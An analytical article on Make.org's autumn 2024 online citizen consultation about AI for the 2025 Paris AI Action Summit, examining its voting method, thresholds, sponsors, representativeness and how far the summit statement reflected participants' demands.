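# Make.org and its citizen consultation on AI for the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

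## What is Make.org, and how does it consult people?

Make.org is a Paris company that runs large online consultations in which anyone can suggest a measure in a sentence and vote on other people's suggestions. It works in civic technology, digital tools intended to help citizens take part in public decisions. Its link to AI governance is a consultation in autumn 2024, in which it and four partners asked the public how AI could serve the public good and passed the results to the organisers of the intergovernmental AI Action Summit held in Paris in 2025.

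France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Governments had held two earlier AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. By the Paris summit, Make.org's method was several years old, and the company had used it on subjects as different as the future of Europe and the aftermath of Covid-19.

### History and scale

Axel Dauchez and Alicia Combaz launched Make.org in 2016. Both had worked at Deezer, the French music-streaming company. Dauchez became its chief executive in 2010 and left in 2014 to head the advertising company Publicis France, according to Aspen Institute Romania's short biography *Axel Dauchez*. Combaz built Deezer's "growth hacking" team, which looked for quick, cheap ways to win users and was the first of its kind in France, according to the OECD's *Alicia Combaz*. The business network Entrepreneurs d'avenir also lists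 Samuel Bernard as a founder, but Make.org's *General Presentation 2025* (2025) mentions only Dauchez and Combaz.

Zonebourse's business record *Axel Dauchez* dates his role as founder of Make.org to 1 November 2015 but elsewhere gives the founding year as 2016. Both dates may be right, since the founders may have registered the company some months before they launched the platform.

Make.org has offices in Paris, Brussels and Berlin. The entry *Make.org* in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology, lists 8.1 million participants as of May 2022. The company now claims 12.1 million participants and 428,395 proposals on its French home page, *Réinventer l’engagement pour un avenir plus résilient*. A proposal is one short suggestion that a participant writes and others vote on.

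WeEuropeans, which Make.org ran with the association Civico Europa before the 2019 European elections, illustrates what such totals consist of. The organisers asked people in 27 countries and 24 languages what concrete steps could "reinvent Europe". People first made proposals and voted on them within their own country. The organisers then translated the ten best-supported proposals from each country and put all 270 to a vote across Europe. They presented the ten winners as a "Citizens' Agenda" at the European Parliament on 22 March 2019.

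*The WeEuropeans initiative* gives the organisers' final count as 1.7 million participants, 11.3 million votes and 30,000 proposals between 4 February and 15 March. European Data Journalism Network's *WeEuropeans* (2019) reported more than 1.5 million people and 9 million votes in mid-March, and The Brussels Times' *Ten citizen proposals to reinvent Europe* also gives the figure of 1.5 million. These totals are probably lower because they were counted earlier. The Network took its figures from Civico Europa, so they do not independently confirm the organisers' count. On the final numbers, participants cast fewer than seven votes each on average and fewer than one in fifty wrote a proposal, so most people took part only by voting on a few proposals.

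The two accounts also disagree about whether the consultation was representative, which matters more than the head count. CIVICO Europa's *#We Europeans* describes it as representative by age, gender and geographical origin, while the European Data Journalism Network called the results "not statistically representative". The Network has the better case, because CIVICO Europa offers no supporting figures and an open invitation gives no reason to expect such a balance. Participants choose to take part (self-selection), so they may differ from the population in ways that a large turnout does not correct.

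### How a consultation works

In each consultation, Make.org asks one open question, which it writes with its client. The fullest description of the later steps is in Make.org's annex to De Facto's *Comment permettre à chacun de mieux s’informer*, a report on a consultation about news and information. De Facto is a French project in which researchers, journalists and teachers work against disinformation.

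Participants answer the question in at most 140 characters, and every proposal begins with "Il faut…" ("We must…"). Human moderators check each proposal against the law and Make.org's moderation charter before it goes online. They may correct spelling but do not rewrite the proposals.

A visitor then sees a sequence of 12 proposals and votes "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on each. With a second click, the visitor can optionally qualify the vote with a label, such as "love it", "realistic", "platitude" or "no way". Visitors can add a proposal at any point. They take part either on Make.org's site or in a widget that news organisations embed in their articles. Participants cannot argue with one another in this format. Make.org sells a separate tool, Dialogue, for comments on longer texts.

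Software that Make.org calls the "emergence algorithm" picks the 12 proposals for each visitor, and no two sequences are the same. Its stated aim is to give every proposal a minimum number of votes and an equal chance of standing out. It also makes the result harder to rig, because a campaign group cannot send its members to vote for a particular proposal if they cannot choose which proposals they see.

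It is less clear how the algorithm does this. In the De Facto annex, Make.org describes the goal but gives no rule, so a reader cannot tell what the minimum number of votes is, or whether a proposal that does well early on then appears more often. Make.org publishes its code, so a programmer could in principle find out. The development record is open too. In *refactor(proposal): migrate Proposal actor to akka-typed*, for example, Bour (2021) proposed rewriting the part of the program that handles proposals. But without a plain statement of the selection rule, the exact rule remains unestablished.

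This matters when proposals get few votes, and figures from an earlier consultation suggest that some do. In April and May 2020, Make.org asked how to invent "the world after" Covid-19, and drew 165,000 participants and 1.7 million votes. The final report, *Consultation citoyenne* (2020), classed a proposal as popular if it had at least 90 votes and a support rate of at least 80% after the votes were weighted by the labels. It does not publish the weights. It classed proposals as controversial if they had about as much strong support as clear rejection, and put a small group that voters heavily rejected in a separate class.

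| What became of the 2020 proposals | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 1,964 | 9.5% |
| Popular | 2,226 | 10.8% |
| Controversial | 273 | 1.3% |
| Heavily rejected by voters | 69 | 0.3% |
| None of these | 16,122 | 78.1% |
| Total | 20,654 | 100% |

The 1.7 million votes average about 91 for each of the roughly 18,700 accepted proposals, almost exactly the minimum of 90. So a proposal that the algorithm showed slightly less often than average could not become popular, whatever people thought of it. The votes may well have been uneven, too. In the De Facto consultation, 27 popular proposals on fact-checking received 8,624 votes, or about 320 each. If the popular proposals of 2020 received anywhere near that number, many others must have received fewer than 90. The last class in the table therefore probably includes both proposals that left people lukewarm and proposals that few people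 saw.

After the vote, Make.org's sociologists and data scientists sort the popular proposals by subject and group similar ones into popular ideas. They use the same procedure to identify controversial ideas. In 2020 the largest popular idea was to favour local consumption, with 306 proposals. The controversial ideas included a universal income, a ban on 5G and an exit from nuclear power. Make.org now says that sociologists "supported by AI" do this work. Somebody has to decide how broad each idea is and what to call it, and publishing the platform's code does not let outsiders check those judgements.

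Make.org argues in the De Facto annex that its results are statistically reliable because each idea rests on dozens or hundreds of proposals with several hundred votes each. This is a fair claim about the people who voted, but it is doubtful for a single proposal at the 2020 threshold. With 90 votes and 80% support, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 90), or about eight percentage points either way, even if the voters were a random sample of all participants. The formula does not apply to the population as a whole because the participants were not randomly selected.

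Who takes part depends a good deal on recruitment. Make.org runs paid advertisements on social networks to reach people outside its clients' circles, and it gives partners material for their newsletters and social media accounts. Media partners bring in their readers through the widget. For the De Facto consultation, these partners included France Info and 20 Minutes, and Make.org acknowledged that the participants resembled those outlets' online readers. Men cast about two thirds of the votes, and people under 25 took little part, based only on participants who chose to state their gender, age and region.

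In a report on civic technology, France's data-protection authority asked how much value contributions can have "when not everybody is participating", and how to judge whether opinions are representative when they depend on people's social and geographical position (CNIL, 2023). A firm can use advertising to attract more participants and target groups that are missing, but the participants are still volunteers rather than a representative sample.

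The format also favors proposals that are hard to vote against. A 140-character sentence has no room to explain what a measure would cost or who would lose by it, and participants don't have to choose between two good things. One popular proposal from 2020 asked for better pay for hospital staff and more money to keep beds open, without saying where the money would come from. The "platitude" label is meant to mark down such proposals, but the weights are unpublished, so the size of its effect is unclear. A high support rate is good evidence that participants did not object to an idea, but weaker evidence that they would put it ahead of something else they wanted.

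### Who pays, and whether the host can be neutral

Make.org is a commercial company, a simplified joint-stock company in French law. Its *About Make.org* describes it as "mission-driven", meaning that it tries to balance a social purpose against the need to stay in business. The entry *Make.org* in Democracy Technologies, an online magazine on digital democracy, lists three kinds of work that provide its income. Public bodies commission debates, often ahead of an election or a new policy. Companies commission consultations of their staff, customers or the wider public. The third kind is the "Great Causes", three-year programmes on a single social problem such as violence against women or disability. Each starts with a public consultation, and a coalition of associations, companies, institutions and media then turns the popular ideas into projects.

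The Make.org Foundation, an endowment fund, carries out those projects. The French company register, Annuaire des Entreprises, dates the fund to 11 January 2017. By the company's count, it has supported more than 90 projects on 15 causes. *Engage for change* reports that one recent consultation of this type, on diversity and inclusion at work, drew 130,061 participants. The Great Causes are also partly a business product. Make.org lists them on its home page among its services to companies.

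Make.org claims 50 public institutions and 80 companies as clients in its *General Presentation 2025*. It lists the European Parliament and NATO among its public and non-profit partners, and Procter & Gamble and Accor among its corporate partners. The Civic Tech Field Guide divides Make.org's users equally among national public bodies, supranational public bodies, businesses and non-governmental organisations. These are shares of clients, so a few large contracts could still make up much of the company's revenue.

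One objection is that Make.org depends on fees from governments and companies, so it has a reason to please them and is poorly placed to host a debate about what they should do. Its sales material gives this objection some support. For the telecoms operator Orange, Make.org asked how "we" could reduce the environmental impact of digital technology "together". The wording spreads responsibility between Orange and its customers, though nothing stopped participants from proposing that Orange sell fewer phones. The consultation collected 6,050 proposals and 2.6 million votes, and among the results Make.org reports to prospective clients is "a significant impact on brand image". Dauchez has also been close to the state. He sat on CAP 22, a committee on reform of the French public sector, and on an advisory committee on foreign affairs, according to Aspen Institute Romania. None of this shows that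 a client ever bought a result, but it is why Make.org's promise of neutrality needs to be backed up.

In their ethics charter (*Ethikcharta von Make.org und der Make.org Stiftung* in the German version), the company and its foundation promise that no partner can influence how a consultation works or alter its results. They refuse to work for political parties or candidates. They also promise to publish the results of every consultation, the names of their partners and of any shareholder with more than 5%, and an explanation of how the algorithms work.

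These promises best protect the counting of votes. A client who wanted to change a result would need Make.org to break a written commitment, and publishing the results makes that riskier. The charter provides much less protection before voting begins. Make.org tells prospective clients that "together, we shape the right question", and a client who helps choose the question has some influence over how people answer, without tampering with any answers. The same applies to the AI consultation, in which the French presidency was a partner.

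An ethics council of three independent figures and two volunteers, whom Make.org draws by lot from past participants, oversees the charter. The council has access to the operational, strategic and financial decisions of both organisations. It reviews their work every three months, publishes a report on whether they have kept to the charter, and examines each project and its partners. This is the most substantial part of the reply, since few private consultation firms would let two members of the public look at their finances. But the charter contains no rule on who appoints the three independent members, and it gives the council no explicit power to stop a project, so the council's influence over the company depends on what it is willing to publish.

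## How was the AI consultation run, and whom did it represent?

The organisers asked one question, which is also the title of the final report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). People answered with one-sentence proposals and quick votes, which is Make.org's usual format. The results went to the working groups preparing the summit.

### Organisers, sponsors and turnout

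Make.org supplied the platform and ran the consultation with four partners: Sciences Po, a Paris university specialising in the social sciences, through its technology and global affairs hub; the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure, also in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; and the French Digital Council (Conseil national du numérique), which advises the government on digital policy. All five partnered with the French Presidency, which hosted the summit.

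The insurer AXA and Capgemini Invent, Capgemini's consulting arm, supported the exercise, according to Make.org's announcement, *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society*. Make.org's project page also lists Fathom as a supporter but doesn't describe its role. Capgemini earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so it had an interest in the subject. There is no sign that a sponsor tampered with the votes. But the final report mixes the citizens' ideas with background essays that nobody voted on, including one headed "Regulate to unlock the full potential of AI".

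Participants could use English or French. Make.org gives conflicting dates for the consultation, though the results don't depend on them. It first announced that the consultation would run from 18 September to 15 November 2024. Its final report gives 16 September to 4 November, while the results page gives a start date of 18 September and the project page a closing date of 28 October. The platform probably opened two days before the announced start, and the closing date probably moved more than once.

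In those seven weeks, 11,661 people cast 121,325 votes, against a target of 100,000. They averaged about ten votes each, slightly less than one full sequence of 12 proposals. They submitted 575 proposals, of which moderators accepted 502. At most about one participant in twenty submitted a proposal.

Make.org's results page gives a different number of proposals, 649. This is more than the number submitted, so moderation cannot account for the difference, and Make.org does not explain it. The discrepancy is minor, because the totals for participants and votes match exactly in both places and the findings are based on the 502 accepted proposals.

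The AI consultation was small by Make.org's standards. Its 2020 consultation on life after Covid-19 drew 14 times as many people. But each accepted proposal on AI received more votes, about 242 on average compared with about 91 in 2020. Janssens and Van De Putte (2026) point out in *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* that even when a platform shows proposals at random, some get more exposure by luck if there are too few users per proposal. The AI consultation had about 23 participants for each accepted proposal and the 2020 one had about nine, so there was less scope for luck to affect exposure in the AI consultation.

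### How votes became findings

Make.org sorted the 502 proposals by their shares of votes. It then applied stricter cut-offs to choose which proposals its analysts would group into ideas.

| Class | Rule for entering the class | Stricter cut-off for use in an idea |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | More than 60% in favour | More than 63% in favour |
| Controversy | Fewer than 60% in favour and more than 15% against | Fewer than 55% in favour and more than 20% against |
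| Rejected | More than 60% against | Not used |
| "Low-frequency" | More than 40% neutral | Not used |

The analysts produced 15 popular ideas, which contain 189 proposals, and 9 controversial ideas, which contain 171. If no proposal is counted twice, about seven in ten of the accepted proposals are part of a published idea.

A participant called Maryline proposed "We need to stop using AI" because of the "perverse uses" already visible. The proposal got 49% in favour and 39% against, with 12% neutral. It was classed as controversial because fewer than 60% were in favour and more than 15% were against, and it also met the stricter test of fewer than 55% in favour and more than 20% against. The analysts grouped it with similar proposals into the controversial idea "Stop the use of AI". The label is fair, but it doesn't show that more people voted for this proposal than against it.

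Another participant, Paul, wanted hospital administrations to adopt AI management and decision-making tools as soon as possible, to save money. 28% voted in favour and 59% against, so about two thirds of those who took a side opposed it. The proposal also counts as controversial, because proposals count as rejected only when more than 60% of votes are against. If it received the average number of votes, three or four more against would have made it a rejected proposal.

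Make.org's results page defines controversial ideas as "both strongly supported and strongly rejected". The definition fits Maryline's proposal well but Paul's poorly. Of the 18 controversial proposals, ten had more votes for than against, six had more against, and two were tied. A policymaker who saw only the label could not tell whether a proposal had near-majority support or had been clearly rejected.

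The rules also leave some cases unclear. A proposal with 55% in favour, 10% against and 35% neutral fits none of the four classes. One with 25% in favour and 65% against fits both "controversy" and "rejected", though presumably rejection takes priority. The cut-offs in the final report use only the three vote shares, but Make.org writes on the results page that its algorithm also takes account of the optional labels, such as "Realistic" or "Nonsense!". That may be standard text on all its results pages.

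"Popular" was also an easier standard to meet in 2024, when the threshold was an unweighted 63%, than in 2020, when it was a weighted 80%. Well over a third of the proposals accepted in 2024 ended up in popular ideas. The weighting makes an exact comparison impossible, but "popular" may not mean the same thing in the AI consultation's report as in Make.org's earlier ones.

Chance may have affected how the proposals were sorted, because the average participant in the AI consultation voted on about 2% of them. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, one of whom works at Make.org, warn in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) that votes this sparse can misrepresent where people agree and disagree. They therefore treat each approval rate as an estimate, with a margin of error, of what it would have been if everyone had voted. By their formula,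 a proposal with 60% support from 242 votes has a 95% range of roughly 54% to 66%.

Both of Make.org's stricter cut-offs, 55% and 63%, lie inside that range. Suppose 60% of all participants would have backed a proposal, and a random 242 of them voted on it. It would have about one chance in six of scoring above 63% and about one in eighteen of scoring below 55%. So some proposals near the border were probably put in the wrong group, but the gap between the two cut-offs worked reasonably well to keep proposals with middling support out of both.

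Some platforms deal with sparse votes by predicting the missing ones. Lequeu and colleagues tested several prediction methods and found that models with similar accuracy could differ substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of support. Make.org's published cut-offs do not use predicted votes, which counts in its favour.

### Why 86% agreement is not a poll result

The top popular idea, "Monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society", has an agreement score of 86%. This score summarises votes on 34 separate proposals, so it does not show that 86% of people want AI monitored. Each proposal was included only because it had already won more than 63% agreement, so the score could not have been below 63%, whatever participants thought about monitoring AI in general.

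Suppose, for example, that ten proposals call for monitoring AI in different ways and each receives the same number of votes. Five win 86% support and five win 50%, so average support is 68%. But the five weaker proposals fail the cut-off, so the popular idea contains only the other five and scores 86%.

The results on public services were similar. The popular idea "Gradually use AI to optimise public services", which includes simplifying administrative tasks, is based on five proposals. The controversial idea "Facilitate administrative procedures with the help of AI" contains 56, and another, on streamlining public administration, has 14 more. One of the contested proposals, to use AI to simplify all administrative procedures and rules, split voters 43% to 43%. The popular version stresses a gradual approach and a continuing role for humans, so people may have been voting on different things.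 Still, anyone who read only the popular ideas would badly overestimate how much participants agreed about AI in public services.

A poll also puts the same question to everyone. If the platform spread the proposals evenly, a participant who cast ten votes, the average, would be expected to see fewer than one of the 34 monitoring proposals. The 86% therefore combines different people's reactions to different proposals. It is good evidence that these 34 proposals were popular with those who saw them, but the votes cannot support the heading under which the final report presents each popular idea, "What the majority of citizens agree on".

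### Who took part

Make.org published the age of voters next to that of the general population.

| Age | Share of votes | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 11% | 13% |
| 25–34 | 10% | 14% |
| 35–44 | 8% | 15% |
| 45–54 | 16% | 16% |
| 55–64 | 24% | 16% |
| 65 and over | 29% | 26% |

People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the comparison population. Those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% but make up 29%. Men cast 50% of the votes, women 46% and non-binary people 4%. About 90% of participation came from ordinary citizens, and the rest from academics and civil-society organisations.

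These figures are mostly shares of votes rather than of people, so someone who voted on 100 proposals counts ten times as much as someone who voted on ten. The voters were older than one might expect for a consultation whose organisers included institutes at two universities. Make.org's usual advertising probably brought in many of the older voters, though the company gives no breakdown.

The age gap alone has a limited effect on the results. If support for a proposal were 20 percentage points higher among voters over 55 than among younger voters, the older group's overrepresentation would raise the proposal's overall score by only about two points. Make.org could have corrected for age by giving younger people's votes more weight, but it could not correct for factors it did not measure, such as education, politics, or how people already felt about AI.

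Make.org's consultation may have overrepresented people worried about AI. In a survey that the Swiss university EPFL sent to randomly chosen addresses in 2025, 31% of respondents had a negative view of AI and its impact on society. In the consultation, 49% voted for Maryline's proposal to stop using AI altogether, a much stronger position, and 44% voted for another proposal to ban it outright. The countries, years and questions differ, and some people may have been voting for Maryline's complaint about "perverse uses" rather than for a ban. But people worried about AI may also have been more likely to click on an invitation to talk about it, which would help explain the difference.

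A larger problem is that it is unclear where the citizens came from. Make.org's announcement invited people "around the world", and The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts "worldwide". The Future Society adds that the experts came from five continents but gives no such detail for the citizens. Make.org doesn't give it either in its final report or on its results page. *The Power of Consensus*, Make.org's article on its method, refers to "thousands of Europeans".

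This appears to have been mainly a French consultation that people elsewhere were free to join, although the exact share of participants from France is unknown. The table compares participants with population figures from INSEE, the French statistics office, which only makes sense if most participants lived in France. Two of the 18 controversial proposals on the English results page are still in French, and the background essays focus on French schools and government programmes. Using only English and French would in any case have excluded most of the world; WeEuropeans, a consultation for one continent, used 24 languages.

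A table of participants by country would have shown where people in the Make.org consultation lived. The French advisory council CIANum later ran its own open consultation on AI and digital policy, from 9 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, and published the départements that were best represented among its 6,122 participants. This let readers see where participants lived, though it did not make them representative.

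### Would a citizens' assembly have done better?

The usual alternative to an open invitation is a citizens' assembly, whose organisers choose participants by lot to reflect the population and give them time to learn and discuss. EPFL ran one on AI in November 2025, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step of the selection.

The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who completed the questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 of them by lot, adjusting each person's chance of selection so that the group would roughly match the population in age, sex, education and political position.

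Self-selection still affects an assembly chosen by lottery. Only about one in forty of the people invited volunteered, and the organisers suspect that the subject deterred some who felt they knew too little about AI. The method does allow part of this self-selection to be measured. University graduates were 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of those who volunteered, and the weighted draw reduced their share to 37.5% of the assembly. People on the right of the political scale were 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the final group. The same comparison is not possible for Make.org's consultation, because the organisation does not publish how many people saw its invitation and ignored it.

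The Swiss participants also had to choose, whereas a Make.org voter can agree with every proposal. The Swiss heard experts and politicians, identified eight groups of issues, cut these to five and settled disputes by vote before approving 20 proposals.

An assembly of forty people is too small for reliable percentages, since each person counts for 2.5 percentage points. Its organisers also have far more influence over what participants hear than the organisers of an open vote do. The professor who introduced the assembly to AI came from the EPFL AI Center itself. By the end, participants had on average a more favourable view of AI, and one of their proposals called for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they did not feel steered. Even so, an open vote without an introductory lecture avoids this particular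 risk.

Lotteries can also be used to select large international groups. At the Paris summit, the French participation company Missions Publiques and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched a Global Coalition for Inclusive AI. Two Missions Publiques staff members described its plan in Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives*. The coalition aimed to bring together 10,000 ordinary citizens from more than 100 countries in 2025 and 2026 to learn about AI and discuss it. Participants would be representative of their own countries by age, gender and education.

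The plan would involve slightly fewer people than Make.org attracted, but it would let the organisers draw rough conclusions about each country. About 100 people per country gives a margin of error of some ten percentage points. The plan is also a much bigger undertaking. According to Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI*, the coalition had the support of three governments, including France's, and more than 80 organisations. By the launch, it had completed a first experiment with 70 students.

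The main advantages of open consultations are speed and low cost. Make.org heard from 11,661 people in seven weeks, without having to provide a venue, experts and facilitators for two weekends. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore, a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, proposes starting with a mass online consultation run through AI companies' chatbots, because she thinks no other format is fast enough. She concedes that its results would have "limited legitimacy" if the participants were unrepresentative. She would therefore treat the results as a first draft, to be corrected by online discussions and then citizens' assemblies.

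Open consultations can also turn up ideas that the organisers did not expect. The organisers asked how AI could serve the public good, which assumed that it could. In fourteen proposals, participants rejected that assumption and called for people to stop using AI, and the final report presented this as a separate idea. An opinion poll with fixed answers would have found this view only if the options had included it. Open consultations have less of an advantage over assemblies than over polls, since the Swiss participants also wrote their own proposals, but 40 people in a room will usually produce a narrower range of ideas than thousands online.

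Open consultations are better suited to collecting ideas than to measuring how many people share them. Self-selection matters much less when collecting ideas, because a single participant is enough to show that an idea exists. Measuring support requires a sample that resembles the population.

Some evidence suggests that a different method would have produced the same broad themes. In Rennes, the city's standing panel of about 30 residents, chosen by lot, examined AI with the help of experts between July 2023 and February 2024. Its main concerns, including transparency and regulation, were consistent with Make.org's findings, according to *IA : la voie citoyenne*, the Conseil national du numérique's account of a public meeting in February 2025. However, the council had co-organised Make.org's consultation, and different groups could easily share concerns this general.

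The Swiss assembly provides a more detailed check, and its views only partly match those in the Make.org consultation. Its members also wanted public education about AI and stronger copyright protection. But they backed help for workers to change careers, while Make.org's voters were divided over making such programmes general. The wording may explain part of this difference, because Make.org's version included requiring companies to train their staff and accepting that some jobs will disappear.

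## What did citizens and experts ask for, and what did the summit deliver?

Participants in Make.org's consultation mostly wanted AI kept under control but disagreed about where to use it. Experts, who answered separately in writing, wanted similar controls but aimed more of them at AI companies. The summit delivered funding, research and new forums, but no binding rules.

### What citizens agreed on

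The four highest-scoring popular ideas on the results page of *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* all concern oversight or protection.

| Popular idea | Agreement | Proposals | What participants asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society | 86% | 34 | Human control over AI, which should remain a tool and not interfere in human decisions |
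| Harmonise ethics and global governance of AI | 85% | 20 | A global or European ethics committee, common standards, and reports on AI like those of the UN's climate panel |
| Leverage AI to safeguard democracies | 84% | 13 | Action against AI-generated fake news and foreign interference, and citizen oversight of surveillance |
| Strengthen legal frameworks to better regulate AI usage | 81% | 12 | New European rules, a dedicated government agency, and a safety mark like the EU's CE label |

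These scores cover only proposals that had already passed the test for popularity, so they are not poll results. Despite its title, "Leverage AI to safeguard democracies" is mostly about protecting democracy from AI, and only one part is about using AI to detect manipulation. Participants rejected a proposal for an "AI-enhanced democracy" platform by 51% to 32%.

The second-largest popular idea, with 27 proposals, was to limit AI to specific uses and sectors. Participants wanted restrictions in education, recruitment and the arms industry, and were more comfortable with AI in medical research. According to the final report, they also backed labelling AI-generated content, letting each user choose whether to switch on AI features, and paying artists whose work AI developers use. Some wanted to halt AI development if it became too harmful to the environment.

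Only three of the 15 popular ideas, containing 16 of the 189 popular proposals, are mainly about using AI more. They cover medical diagnosis, predicting natural disasters and gradual use in public services. Eight of the nine controversial ideas ask for more use of AI or for society to adapt to it. Participants broadly supported restrictions on AI but disagreed about its uses. Make.org's format favours proposals that are hard to vote against, which may partly explain this.

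### What divided them

The votes on individual proposals show how the disagreements varied within a subject. The remaining votes were neutral.

| Subject | Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Offer students AI tools for revision | 40% | 40% |
| Schools | Train secondary teachers to use AI in lessons | 40% | 42% |
| Administration | Automate the sorting and tracking of citizens' requests | 50% | 35% |
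| Administration | Use AI as a "cost killer" | 40% | 44% |
| Justice | Give AI a major role in investigations to speed them up | 50% | 36% |
| Justice | Help judges manage and apply sentences for repeat offenders | 33% | 55% |
| Ban | Ban AI outright | 44% | 38% |

Participants apparently wanted schools to teach caution about AI more than they wanted schools to adopt it. A popular idea included compulsory introductory courses on AI to teach students about bias and risk. AI courses were also part of a controversial idea, alongside AI tools for students and teachers, so the purpose of a lesson seems to have mattered more than its content.

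At a public meeting transcribed by the Conseil national du numérique, Make.org's president, Axel Dauchez, explained the split over public services by saying that citizens were fairly favourable to AI there but objected when it replaced human decisions instead of informing them. The votes on justice partly support this, since participants were more willing to let AI speed up investigations than to involve it in sentencing. But the sentencing proposal lost heavily even though it left the judge in charge, so human control was not enough to win people over. Cost-cutting also seems to have put voters off, as Dauchez acknowledged when he said that citizens did not want AI only to streamline services. Contested proposals on administration also far outnumbered popular ones, so "fairly favourable" is a generous description.

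Participants were similarly split on work. They agreed that governments should prepare for job losses and help those affected, but not that everyone should retrain for AI. One contested proposal was to train people to use AI so that they perform better at work. The vote was 45% for and 38% against, too close for the proposal to count as popular. It came from a participant called "Axa", which is also the name of the insurer that sponsored the consultation, though the company may not have written it.

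Some voters distrusted the whole enterprise. A call to "build confidence in AI" and make it an ethical tool for everyone lost by 32% to 53%, a worse result than the outright ban received.

### What the experts asked for

Academics, research institutes and civil-society organisations could send written contributions on the summit's main themes. Nobody voted on these. The Future Society led this part of the work and drew on more than 200 contributors, including trade unions and scientific organisations. The result was a list of 15 proposed deliverables, meaning things that the summit could announce or launch, and five priority areas:

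- Global governance, with international scientific cooperation on AI risks and a real role for civil society and poorer countries.
- Shared safety standards, with clear thresholds for oversight and a report card on companies' commitments.
- Education in AI and critical thinking, together with an international task force on disruption to jobs.
- The environment, with a public "GreenAI Leaderboard" and mandatory efficiency standards.
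- AI in the public interest, especially for healthcare, climate action and the fight against disinformation.

The report card is the clearest example of the experts going further than the citizens. AI companies had made voluntary promises at the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, but no mechanism existed to check whether they kept them. A report card would make any failures public. OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* describes the report card and three other deliverables: international auditing standards, a joint testing framework for government AI safety institutes, and an "AI Commons" through which citizens could help design AI.

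OpenMined, which develops ways to examine AI systems without exposing private data, says its submission inspired all four. If so, one contributor out of 200 influenced more than a quarter of the deliverables. Others may have asked for the same things, but well-prepared organisations clearly had an opportunity to shape the outcome. Auditing standards would also create demand for the kind of tools OpenMined builds.

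The organisers stressed how closely citizens and experts agreed. Constance Bommelaer de Leusse of the École normale supérieure told the same public meeting that the two groups shared most of their hopes and solutions. She said this showed that citizens had good instincts. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) summed up what both groups expected from governments and companies as "constructive vigilance".

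Citizens and experts both wanted international scientific reports or cooperation, education about AI's risks, less environmental damage, and AI for health and climate. But the organisers drew this comparison themselves. Make.org analysed the citizens' votes, and The Future Society led the work on the experts' submissions. They compared broad themes, on which it is easy to agree. None of the citizens' popular ideas involved checking whether companies keep their promises, and none of the five priority areas reflects the demand to stop AI. "Constructive vigilance" describes the middle of the debate well enough, but it leaves out the 44% who voted for an outright ban.

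### How the results reached the summit

*AI and Democracy* (2024), the launch announcement, promised that a summary would be presented to the summit's organisers in December 2024. The results went to the summit's envoys and working groups that month, about two months before the leaders met. That was late for starting anything large, but early enough to influence wording or add support to an existing plan.

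The French government's press kit for the summit listed the consultation among the ways to take part in the preparations and credited it with "several thousand contributions". The public submitted only 575 proposals and there were about 200 experts, so this figure must include people who only voted.

Bommelaer de Leusse and Dauchez presented the findings on 7 February 2025 at the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, a constitutional assembly that represents French civil society. Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital technology, helped open the meeting. She said she wanted the summit to be as inclusive as possible, and that people would not adopt AI if it caused fear and division. Listening to citizens was partly a way for the government to encourage adoption.

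On 11 February, Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society presented both sets of results at an official side event on civil society and global governance, not at the leaders' meeting. Nearly 100 experts attended, according to Renaissance Numérique, which co-organised the event. It was one of at least 70 side events that day, and most attendees already wanted civil society to have a larger role.

### What the summit statement contains

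The final statement lists 60 signatories, including the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign (techUK, *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*). The statement does not mention the consultation.

| Request | What the statement offers |
|---|---|
| Monitor AI and keep it under human control | A general aim that AI should be "human-centric" and safe, but no body to monitor it |
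| Common global governance | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel |
| Protect democracy from disinformation | A promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" |
| Stronger laws and limits on use | No new legal obligations or limits |
| Protect artists' work | Intellectual property as one topic for "global reflection" |
| Protect personal data | No specific mention |
| Manage the effects on jobs | A network of observatories to study them |
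| Reduce AI's environmental impact | An observatory on energy use with the International Energy Agency, and promotion of sustainable AI |
| Check companies' commitments | A note of the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits |

The statement covers most of the subjects that participants raised, but turns demands for rules into plans for study and discussion. For example, Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* welcomes the inclusion of information integrity but criticises the lack of concrete measures. Participants also wanted to restrict AI in the arms sector, but this was never likely to succeed because the statement applies only to civil uses, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

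A summit declaration that needs agreement from about 60 signatories, including China and the European Union, will rarely contain binding rules, so it is fairer to judge the summit by whether it launched anything that participants had asked for.

### Did the summit implement 55% of the recommendations?

On 28 February 2025, The Future Society concluded that the summit had implemented 55% of the consultation's recommendations. It counted four main achievements: Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest; the observatories on work; a leaderboard that compares the energy use of AI models; and the international scientific report on AI safety. It found no agreed risk thresholds, no way to hold companies to their commitments and no framework for including civil society.

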